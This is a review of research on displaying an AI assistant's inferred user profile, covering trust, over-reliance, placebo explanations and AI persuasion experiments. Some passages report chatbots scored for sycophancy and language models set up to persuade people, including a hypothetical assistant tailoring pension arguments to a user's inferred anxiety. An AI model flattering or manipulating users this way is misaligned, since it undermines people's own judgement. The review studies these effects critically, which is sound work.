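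The trust questionnaire was also very coarse, with only one statement, "I trust the information provided by the system", rated from 1 to 7. Participants rated it after using the plain chat window and again after using the panel with controls, but not after using the panel without controls. The ratings therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the profile from the effect of being able to change it. Any difference between them could also reflect practice, because the paper describes shuffling the tasks but not the order of the interfaces.

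In the interviews, the researchers asked whether and how seeing the dashboard had affected participants' trust. People may be wrong about what changed their minds, but their reasons are still informative. Some participants said their trust had not changed because the attributes on the panel didn't matter for their task. They were arguably reasoning better than the ten who based their trust on the profile's accuracy, since a correct profile is weak evidence of a good answer.

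Trust dropped most sharply when participants used the controls to change their profiles. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status towards "low", and got an eight-day itinerary. Three participants received longer and more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman who got better answers this way said she was sad that the settings that produced them didn't match her own profile.

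Like the hypothetical poor traveller to Hawaii, she got the worse answer when the profile was correct. She noticed something was wrong by comparing two answers, which she could do only because she had the controls. The panel alone would have correctly shown "female" and given her no reason for doubt.

Comparing two answers can also mislead users, because chatbots often word an answer differently the second time even when nothing has changed. A user who toggles the gender setting once may mistake random variation for an effect of gender. In this case the participants were probably right that the setting mattered. When the researchers changed the represented gender for 30 test questions, another model correctly identified which answer was meant for a man and which for a woman in 28 of them. The test did not assess which answer was better.

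Participants liked the dashboard. On average, they rated their desire to see the profile in future at 6.11 out of 7, and their desire to have its controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard again than the plain chat window. But people can like a panel that doesn't improve their judgement, as the invented example of the reassuring display showed.

### How much a count from 19 people can say

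Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven raised privacy concerns. Three of the seven worried that the information would be used for targeted advertising. One woman found the panel a little offensive but said that if the profile was always there, she would prefer to see it and be able to adjust it.

Counts like these are easy to over-read. Five out of 19 is 26%, but even if the 19 had been a random sample of chatbot users, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 49%. They were not a random sample, and the count comes from what people happened to bring up in conversation, so it leaves out anyone who felt uneasy but didn't mention it.

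A sample of this size is better for finding out what kinds of reaction exist. If one user in ten reacts in a particular way, 19 randomly chosen people will include at least one of them 86% of the time (1 − 0.9^19). The study is most likely to miss the reactions of people the researchers did not recruit. One participant imagined how a poor person would feel having to click "low" on their own status. Graduates can raise that worry in interviews, but finding out how poor users feel about it would take a different sample.

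### When an inference feels intrusive

The four attributes on the TalkTuner panel are fairly bland. Monteiro and colleagues showed people much more personal conclusions, drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. Their prototype, the Reflective Layer, produced the sample entry about feeling work pressure while sick.

The 18 participants were American, aged 18 to 54, and mostly used chatbots every day. Each uploaded an export of their chats. The tool took up to four messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations, an average of 208 messages per person. One OpenAI model extracted facts from the messages, and a stronger one drew an average of 411 conclusions per person from those facts, or about two per message.

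Because this pipeline was separate from ChatGPT, nobody knows whether its conclusions ever influenced an answer. The study is therefore good evidence of how people react to seeing inferences about themselves, but no evidence of how they would use a display of what ChatGPT had actually inferred. The researchers also did not measure trust in ChatGPT's answers.

After browsing for about 15 minutes, each participant rated 12 inferences, two from each of six categories such as relationships, interests and goals. In each category, the participant picked one inference that stood out to them, and the tool then added the one it scored as most sensitive among the rest. One rating was missing, which left 215 in total.

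Mean comfort was 3.97 out of 5. Asked about their feelings afterwards, participants scored high on "interested" (4.33) and low on "afraid" (1.72) and "upset" (1.67). One compared the experience to reading a journal. The profile entries they saw were skewed towards the sensitive and striking, so comfort with an average entry could well be higher. But the sample biases comfort upwards, because people who dread what their chats reveal are unlikely to upload them for a study.

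The average also doesn't show that 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. One woman saw an inference about persevering under strain, which the tool had drawn from messages about caregiving and coursework. It brought back memories of that time, and she was taken aback by how much she had shared with OpenAI. She reported both interest and distress, and attributed the distress to that one inference.

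Two ratings largely separated the inferences participants were comfortable with from those they were not: whether the inference felt like a violation of personal boundaries, and whether the participant had expected the system to make it.

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Mean comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
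| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The link between intrusiveness and discomfort is partly built into the wording, since few people would say they are comfortable with something that violates their boundaries. But among inferences that people found intrusive, the unexpected ones scored 1.43 points lower for comfort than the expected ones. When an inference surprised them, participants were bothered more by how the system could have known it than by what it knew. One woman did not dispute the tool's suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but she had not realised that anyone could work it out from what she had typed.

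If surprise is part of what unsettles people, a profile that is always on screen might become less unsettling with time, or it might keep surprising them as the assistant learns more. Each participant in this study looked at their profile only once, so either is possible.

Inaccurate inferences also caused discomfort, and at a higher rate than accurate ones. Participants judged 166 of the 215 inferences accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of those, or 9%. They judged about 34 inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of those, or roughly two thirds. Several errors occurred because the tool failed to identify why the user had typed something. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for a job, and the tool attributed a detail in it to the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business and found acting listed as an interest. A third objected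 that the tool had treated a one-off request as a habit.

These mistakes would matter in a display even if they offended nobody. A user who sees "interested in acting" can tell that the conclusion is wrong, and can read the message behind it to see how the error arose. The Reflective Layer linked each inference to its source messages, and participants used the links to decide whether a claim was misread or invented. A TalkTuner-style panel has no such links, because its percentages come from the model's activations rather than a list of facts.

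Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not worth the system knowing, usually because the inference fell outside what they regarded as their main use of ChatGPT. One participant who used it mostly for work, for example, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or feelings. Others did not see how the knowledge would be useful. A few had more serious reasons, such as an inference that touched on gender identity in the current political climate or one that revealed unpublished research.

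Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers or third-party tools using the inferences than with the AI platform using them. Average comfort was 3.75 for the platform using an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it to choose ads, and 2.34 for third-party tools using it to act on the user's behalf. The difference between 2.58 and 2.34 means little, because about half of the participants found the third-party tools too abstract to think about separately, and 137 of the 215 inferences got the same rating for tools as for advertisers. The gap between the platform and the other two is much clearer, but each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the inferences or to the inferences being used for ads. One participant explained that they had knowingly accepted a downside to using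 ChatGPT in exchange for help with emails, but had made no such agreement with anyone else.

In the researchers' model, participants were more comfortable with the platform using inferences they found useful, and less comfortable with it using ones they found intrusive. Once the model included ratings of usefulness and intrusiveness, accuracy added almost nothing, probably because most of the accurate inferences were also useful. In the TalkTuner interviews, by contrast, people gave accuracy as a reason for trust. Someone could be comfortable with a platform holding a profile of them without knowing whether to believe its answers.

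### Deferring to the profile

TalkTuner's participants knew their own gender, so they had no trouble clicking the button to correct the panel when it was wrong. People seem to be much less sure whether a profile is right when it describes their personality.

Before today's chatbots existed, Warshaw and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, showed 18 volunteers a personality and values profile that an algorithm had written from their own social media posts. The algorithm counted the kinds of words each person used, scored them on traits such as extroversion and neuroticism, and compared the scores with those of the rest of the population. The profile was a short paragraph about the volunteer's most distinctive traits, which the volunteer could edit.

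Participants found the profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much because they trusted the algorithm as an expert. This suggests that users may not catch the errors in a displayed profile. Few people know their percentile for conscientiousness the way they know their age, so they may struggle to judge whether a profile has it right. A user whose profile includes "prefers routine" may accept the description and start to explain their own behaviour by it.

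The profiles probably did not deserve so much deference. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, a newspaper report that includes interviews with the researchers, 17 of the 18 participants agreed that the algorithm had captured their personality, although some had connected only a professional account and others rarely posted. The reporter tried the algorithm on an old Facebook account full of posts from high school and was also impressed. Part of that profile said that the reporter enjoyed familiar routines, which is true of a great many people. If people find a profile accurate however little data the algorithm had, their impression is a poor guide to its quality, and they might have found a sham profile nearly as convincing.

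The volunteers also said they were uncomfortable sharing their profiles in many situations, yet more than half shared them in each scenario the researchers offered. Good Times reports that 13 of 14 did so to get recommendations for local events and 10 of 17 did so in a mock job application. Some feared that refusing would look as if they had something to hide, and some thought companies would take the information anyway. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but they are still a reason for caution about the Reflective Layer's ratings, because a low comfort score for advertisers may not mean that people would refuse to share their profiles with them.

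In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people texted a companion chatbot for a month, exchanging an average of about 159 messages each. Then, in a two-hour interview, they saw a map of the topics and values that a modern language model had extracted from their chats, with the evidence for each. They also saw the model answer questions as if it were them and explain its reasoning about their values.

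Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. The model's predictions of participants' answers to a standard 57-question values survey matched their real answers only moderately. It tended to overestimate how much they valued independence of thought and action and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Participants did object when the model made too much of something they had happened to mention or missed a cultural nuance.

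A moderate match could reasonably persuade someone that the model understands something, so the 13 were not necessarily gullible. It is also unclear whether seeing the model's conclusions persuaded them, because the model also imitated them and defended those conclusions. Yun and colleagues still warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding to mislead people. They also warn that users may rely too much on an AI's explanation of its claims about them. Showing evidence for each inference helps users check it, as in the Reflective Layer study, but it can also make a mediocre profile more convincing.

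### Finding out what an assistant remembers

Interviews about stored memories are less directly relevant to the question than studies of inferences, but most participants were talking about a product they used.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China aged 19 to 27, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Many misunderstood how it worked. Some thought the assistant forgot everything when they closed a chat, and others thought it added their conversations to the model's training data. One had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another, an AI researcher, had never used the feature. A profile page can't improve the judgement of people who don't open it, and these were young, well-educated users. In the TalkTuner study, by contrast, the panel sat next to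 the chat, and the researchers made sure everyone saw it.

The interviewers also asked about inferences. One participant compared having an assistant make inferences about them to "running naked". Others wanted the assistant to tell them what it had inferred and let them delete it, and one wanted to see how confident it was. The Reflective Layer has similar features, and its users were mostly curious. Comparing the two groups can't show whether seeing a profile makes people less afraid of profiling, because Zhang and colleagues asked young people in China about an idea, while the Reflective Layer's users were Americans of various ages rating specific entries.

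In contrast, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about its memory in *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. They wanted the memories to be easier to see and control. One likely cause of the surprise is that users rarely ask ChatGPT to remember anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without the user asking.

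In one study of about 20 people, most were unpleasantly surprised, while in another most were interested and comfortable. Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers summarised the reactions. The Reflective Layer's participants were comfortable on average, but 14 out of 18 disliked at least one inference. Neither study compared how people felt about the assistant before and after seeing their profile, so neither shows whether seeing it made them more or less worried.

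Being remembered can also make people feel closer to an assistant. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of AI companions said that the companion's memory of past conversations gave the relationship continuity, and that they gradually told it more. One participant was more guarded with ChatGPT, which they described as a "very intelligent box". Seeing a detailed and flattering profile could create similar closeness and raise users' trust in an assistant, regardless of how good its advice is. The participants had chosen their companions for company, so the effect may be weaker for an assistant that people use for tasks such as planning a trip.

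The complaint most relevant to calibration came from a participant in China, who said that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but not which memories it had used in an answer. A user deciding whether to believe a particular piece of advice needs to know which memories went into it. The display has since moved further from showing this. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the default list of memories with a "Memory Summary", in which users no longer see the individual entries unless they look for them.

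## Controlled experiments on transparency, trust and reliance

A randomised experiment can measure how much a display changes trust by showing it to some people and not to others. Interviews can't measure this, because people who have seen a profile can only guess how they would have felt without it. Probably the closest randomised experiment displayed the traits of a chatbot, not those of its user.

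In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 American adults to design a companion chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt describing the companion, then chatted with it for ten minutes. The chatbots ran on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Before chatting, 42 participants saw a circular chart of the personality their prompt was likely to produce, while the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions.

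The chart came from the model's activations, as the TalkTuner panel did. For each of eight traits, such as empathy, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposite instructions. They subtracted the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other, which gave a direction called a persona vector. The score for a new prompt is:

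s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, b is the persona vector, and s measures how far the prompt pushes the model along b. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest score they could get from prompts written to be extreme.

To check the scores, the researchers generated prompts that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 34% for hallucination. The chart was therefore least accurate for hallucination, the trait that matters most to someone deciding whether to believe the chatbot.

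Before seeing any chart, all participants predicted their chatbot's traits, and on average they misjudged 11 of the 15 that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. These errors are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than they seem, because predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy). Participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait, but misjudged the amount on a scale they had never seen. The researchers also had to convert participants' ratings to that scale, and acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

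Participants rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again, similar to the ratings for TalkTuner. After the chat, they reported more trust in their chatbot than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = .042, d = 0.46). But they were no more confident than the control group that they could predict unintended behaviour, they revised their prompts about as often, and they ended up with similar chatbots.

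### Whether the chart raised trust

The trust result is fragile because the group assigned to see the chart already trusted its chatbots somewhat more before seeing it. Karny and colleagues asked about trust at that point and again after the chat. The effect sizes in the first and last rows below are calculated from the published t values and group sizes.

| Difference between the groups | Effect size (d) | p |
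|---|---|---|
| Trust before seeing the chart | 0.29 | .193 |
| Trust after the chat | 0.46 | .042 |
| Change in trust | 0.18 | .437 |

The paper treats the groups as equal at the start because the difference between them then was not statistically significant. But with 80 people, random assignment can easily produce a difference of that size, and it would carry over into the later ratings. More than half of the final gap may have existed before anyone saw a chart. When the researchers compared how much each group's trust had changed, they found no reliable difference.

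The p-value of .042 is also one of ten that the paper lists for its questionnaire, with no correction for multiple tests. If the chart had no effect and the ten tests were independent, at least one would fall below .05 about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). That overstates the problem a little, since the tests overlap and the researchers had planned to examine trust. Counting only the four questions that both groups answered after the chat, the chance is about 19%, and a standard correction would require a p-value below .0125, which the trust result also fails to meet.

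The experiment is compatible with the chart having raised trust modestly or not at all. Change scores are noisy, and a single question is a crude measure of trust.

### Why a rise in trust would not be enough

If the rise was real, the chart group trusted its chatbots more even though the two groups had built similar ones. The study can't show which group's trust was better calibrated, because nobody scored the chatbots' replies and a rating of 5.60 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

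For trust to become better calibrated, people with a sycophantic or unreliable chatbot would have to trust it less, and people with a good one would have to trust it more or the same amount. An increase in average trust doesn't show that either happened. Participants in this experiment had expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the chart showed, so those who took it at face value should often have become more wary. If average trust rose anyway, the more likely cause is that people found having a chart reassuring.

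At least one participant used the chart as a warning. They had asked for a truthful companion, noticed that honesty had little weight in the chart, and then caught the chatbot saying something false. A useful display would do this for many people, but one comment can't show how often it happened. Karny and colleagues measured participants' predictions only before the chart appeared. Afterwards they asked how confident participants were in their ability to predict, which doesn't measure how well they could predict.

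Some researchers see a rise in trust as a benefit in itself. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, proposes that people will trust an AI more, and think it fairer, if they can see, understand and contest what it remembers about them, even when it still remembers far more than they do. That is plausible, and fairness matters, but increasing trust and perceived fairness is a different goal from helping users judge the assistant's answers.

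### Empty explanations and broken links

Researchers can test whether people respond to the contents of a display by removing or falsifying those contents. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) did this with a mock nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch despite this dislike.

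Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw real explanations of how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and how certain it was. The other ten saw placebo explanations, which were phrased as reasons but gave no information. One explanation for why the app needed these details was "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebos and all ten who saw real explanations. Six people who saw real explanations strongly agreed, compared with three who saw placebos. Behaviour followed a similar pattern. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

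With ten people per group, a difference of four to none could be chance (exact test, p = .09). Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, because the mother would put up with it if avoiding it slowed her progress too much. But the app's advice conflicted with something the participants knew about her, and an uninformative sentence may have led some of them to set that knowledge aside. A profile display is supposed to get people to use such knowledge.

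In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, who rated how accurate, believable and trustworthy each answer was. Adding references and links raised trust, and broken, invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Participants could click the links to check them, and those shown links clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

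Displays of uncertainty lowered trust in the same experiment. Li and Aral coloured the parts of an answer by the AI's confidence in them. Trust fell most when only the doubtful passages were coloured, but it also fell when confident passages were coloured too. Users seem to have read the colouring as a general warning. A profile panel with percentages beside each attribute might similarly make people doubt every answer a little without helping them find the bad ones.

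The amount of information can matter too, at least to people already unhappy with the result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless graders. Students saw the adjusted grade alone, the grade with a paragraph about the adjustment, or the grade and paragraph plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. They then rated their trust in the grading from 0 to 6.

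| What students saw | Trust if the grade was about as expected | Trust if the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Across all students, the amount of information had no reliable effect on trust. Among those disappointed by their grade, the paragraph seemed to restore trust, but the extra figures seemed to undo that. The groups were small, so the exact pattern needs replication. Kizilcec suggests that the figures either confused students or drew their attention back to the bad grade.

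The explanation made disappointed students trust the grading about as much as other students did, whether or not their grades were fair. If some of them had good reason to complain, the explanation made their trust less accurate. Similarly, a paragraph on how the assistant works might satisfy a user who is surprised by a wrong entry in their profile, even though it doesn't correct the entry.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that making a working emotion detector transparent led some participants to think it was more accurate and others to think it was less accurate. An average effect close to zero, like the one in the grading study, can therefore hide real effects on individuals.

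### What a sham profile would probably do

The experiments so far used false explanations and links. A sham profile would contain false claims about the user, and a few studies have done something similar.

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A meter beside the text purported to show how positive or negative their writing was, but it moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. Users gave it a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

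This was a pilot with 12 people and no comparison group, and the researchers changed the design between the first four participants. It is useful for showing how people convinced themselves that the meter worked. Several tested it by typing cheerful or gloomy words and were satisfied with the result. One blamed themselves for not giving it enough input. Three wrote as if it could detect how they really felt, beyond what their words expressed. Users who can experiment with a display therefore may not discover that it conveys no real information, which is a reason for caution about TalkTuner's controls as well.

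A written profile has a further advantage over a meter, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of personality as accurate descriptions of themselves. This is called the Barnum effect, and the classic study is Forer's from 1949. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) describes Barnum statements as deliberately broad enough for most people to endorse, and notes that the effect draws on people's readiness to accept positive feedback. For example, "You have abilities you have not yet put to full use" would suit almost any user.

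Flattery also made a difference when the supposed source was an AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in mock astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. The participants then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, which they believed came from an AI, from astrology or from their personality. Half received favourable predictions and half received unfavourable ones.

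The researchers estimated that a typical participant would rate the validity of favourable AI predictions at about 5.1 out of 7, and would rate how personal they felt slightly higher. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity. People who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI. The researchers found no evidence that more analytical participants were less likely to believe the AI predictions.

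The study had no genuine predictions, so it can't show how much more convincing they would have been. It does suggest that users may find a true but unflattering profile less believable than a false and flattering one, which would be a problem for honest displays.

Believing that a system is adapting to them can also change people's expectations and performance. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and falsely told some that an adaptive AI was supporting them. Participants who believed this expected to do better, and still expected this after finishing the task. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people with a fake AI performed better and responded faster even when the researchers had told them it would work badly. Showing users that an assistant has adapted to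 them might produce some of this optimism, whatever the profile contains.

Put together, these results suggest that a sham profile's success would depend on what it described:

- Vague, favourable statements about personality or working style would probably raise trust almost as much as a real profile, because users have no easy way to check them.
- A wrong gender or age would probably fail, because the user knows the right answer without having to look anything up.
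- Another user's profile would probably do worse than a vague one, since it would contain specific details that didn't fit.

The broken links are a reason not to rely too much on the second prediction, because people could have checked them and the falsehood still made no difference. But checking a link requires clicking and some reading, whereas people can see at a glance that a panel has their gender wrong.

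If real and sham profiles did raise trust equally, the rise would come from seeing any profile at all, or from how pleasant it was to read. A real profile could still help people tell good answers from bad ones, but detecting that would require a measure of reliance, which most of these studies lacked.

### Experiments that measured reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both trust and reliance. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, had 306 people judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave a first answer, saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also use a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces to explore why the AI had made it.

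The results below use the paper's measures of appropriate reliance, but relative self-reliance is reversed to show how often people gave up a correct answer.

| What accompanied the AI's prediction | Moved from a wrong answer to correct advice | Gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 43% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 77% | 67% |
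| Scripted chat built around the user's own reasons | 52% | 74% | 64% |
| Chat run by GPT-4 | 48% | 89% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer. Only the scripted chat made them reliably more likely to accept a correction, and that result did not meet the paper's stricter significance threshold. Final accuracy hardly changed, since the AI was usually right. No group matched the AI's own accuracy of 70%.

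Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, and each of these counted towards the third column only when the participant's own first answer had been right, so the individual percentages are rough. The differences between interfaces are more reliable, and the rise from 43% to between 71% and 89% is too large to attribute to noise.

According to the abstract, the conversational interface led to higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's tests found no significant difference between them. Participants who used the dashboard or the scripted chats scored higher than the control group on the part of the trust questionnaire about whether the system is understandable and predictable, but not reliably higher on the parts about competence or trust itself. They felt that they understood the AI better, but they also made more mistakes by following it.

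He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. The results for the GPT-4 chat fit this account well. Its users spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the control group. Yet they were worse than users of the other explanation interfaces at naming the features that had mattered most to the AI, and the most likely to give up a correct answer. A fluent assistant that explains its profile of a user in conversation could have the same effect, although people may respond differently to explanations about their own age or goals than to ones about a loan applicant's credit history.

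The scripted chat built around the user's own reasons is the closest of the five to personalisation. It compared the factors a participant had picked as important with those the AI had used. The researchers hoped this would make people reflect, but it did no better than the ordinary scripted chat.

### Making people think first

If people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent instead of reading it critically, one remedy is to make them think before they can accept its advice. Designers call devices that do this cognitive forcing functions. Checklists and enforced pauses in medicine and aviation are examples.

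Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants chose which ingredient to remove from a photographed meal to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some worked without any AI.

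When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed it 48% of the time, and the share choosing the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People working without the AI got 49% of the same items right. This suggests that many people who followed the AI could have found the right answer themselves, and that the forcing designs prevented only some of the errors its advice caused.

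Across all items, the forcing designs made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the items, these averages imply that people followed its correct suggestions slightly less often, roughly 67% of the time instead of 72%. The acceptance gap would then have grown from about 8 points to about 19. This is a rough calculation from published averages, but a wider gap is what one would hope for from an informative display, and the accuracy figures alone would not have shown it.

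The benefit shrank on harder decisions. When Buçinca and colleagues scored participants on both the ingredient they removed and its replacement, the forcing designs reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestions only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. On that measure, the designs clearly helped only participants who enjoy effortful thinking, though those who don't are perhaps the people who most need help.

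In this experiment, people who trusted the AI more followed its wrong choices of ingredient more often, but not its correct ones, so trust ratings would have been a misleading measure of how well a design worked. The designs that reduced over-reliance the most were also the least liked. A company that chose its profile display by asking users which version they preferred could easily pick the one that does the least to reduce over-reliance.

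### Trials of memory in assistants

Newer studies have begun to test assistants that remember their users, but those closest to a profile display either don't vary the display or don't measure trust calibration. *Tailored to you* (2026) compares a chatbot that forgets everything between sessions with one that remembers what the user says and one that starts with personal information from a survey. It examines whether memory makes people feel closer to the chatbot, disclose more and accept incorrect information. A trial of profile displays would need to measure whether people accept incorrect information, but this study varies the information the chatbot has, not what the user can see.

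*What should AI forget?* (2026) varies what users can see and do by comparing ways of controlling an assistant's memory. It measures usability, mental effort, how well participants feel they understand the memory, and trust in how the assistant manages it. It corrects for testing four outcomes, which the experiment on chatbot personalities did not. But someone can reasonably trust an assistant to delete a memory on request without knowing whether to believe its tax advice, so this measure of trust doesn't show whether users trust the assistant's answers appropriately.

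The layout of a display may matter less than designers expect. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared a collapsible list of sources in a conversational AI with three other ways of showing them, including a sidebar and cards that appear under the cursor. None of the three differed significantly from the list in how much people trusted the system.

### Whether the tests were too easy to show a benefit

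The experiments arguably gave displays little chance to help, and Karny and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. Designing a supportive companion is easy, since most sensible prompts will produce an acceptable one. Participants without the chart already rated their success at getting the character they wanted at 5.97 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. Toxicity rarely arose. A harder task, such as fixing a chatbot that flatters users into bad decisions, might have given people a reason to use the chart.

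Ten minutes was also short, and participants in both groups complained that they had too little time to test and adjust their chatbots. On average they submitted fewer than two prompts, and one or two examples are too few to learn what a sycophancy score of 0.4 means in practice. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment would also have missed a moderate benefit (d = 0.5) about 40% of the time.

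Training might also help. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial about an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance. Participants in the chart study got a pop-up about how to read the chart, but no practice in deciding when to distrust the chatbot. The researchers also suggest adding cognitive forcing to the chart, and the meal experiment gives some reason to try this.

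The hour that people spent with the GPT-4 loan assistant shows that more time is not enough by itself. However, this was a single session, and nobody told participants when they had been wrong. Someone who uses a profile panel for months may find out that the assistant's travel advice was bad and connect this to the panel's mistake about their budget. They may just as well stop looking at the panel after the first week.

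The best argument for profile displays is that they differ from the explanations in these experiments. An explanation of a loan decision gives reasons to accept the AI's answer, and the participant knows nothing about the applicant that the AI doesn't. A profile only lists what the assistant has inferred about the user, who already knows whether much of it is true. A user who has just sold a company, for example, can see that "budget: low" is wrong without knowing anything about AI or airlines. The failures of explanations may therefore not predict how well profile displays would work.

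The meal experiment limits this argument, because participants there also had useful knowledge and often failed to apply it after seeing the AI's answer. The advantage also disappears for parts of a profile that users can't easily check, such as personality scores. A fair test would use facts that people know about themselves, on tasks where getting those facts wrong leads to a bad answer.

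## Persuasion experiments on whether self-knowledge protects against tailored messages

Users who can see what an assistant has inferred about them might notice when it uses those inferences to persuade them. For example, an assistant could recommend the same pension to everyone but stress safety to a user it has classed as anxious and growth to one it has classed as ambitious. To test whether seeing the profile protects users from such tailored messages, researchers would have to show them the assistant's own profile of them and measure how much its arguments persuade them. No such experiment seems to exist, so the best available evidence comes from experiments on advertisements and on chatbots that argue for a position.

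### How much personal information adds to persuasion

Protecting users against tailored messages matters more if tailoring makes messages much more persuasive. In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models set up to change their minds. Some models had personal information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, and their age, gender and party. Using this information moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point.

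By comparison, a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one to use plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A display that cancelled the whole benefit of tailoring would therefore have reduced persuasion by only about 5%.

People often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) for the opposite conclusion. In the study, 900 participants held short debates with another person or with GPT-4, and some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it.

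That figure combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating a machine. Comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of the information. The paper first reported a significant difference between the two, but an *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error and changed the result to 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = .07).

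The two results conflict less than they seem to. Converted roughly to standard deviations, the advantage of personal information is about 0.02 in the large experiment and 0.22 in the debates, but the interval for the debates runs from about −0.02 to 0.45, which includes the large experiment's estimate. The large experiment deserves more weight because its estimate is far more precise.

Results from other experiments also conflict on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across four studies that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small but consistent advantage for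 political ads that matched people's personality. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage from tailoring messages to demographics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that tailored messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

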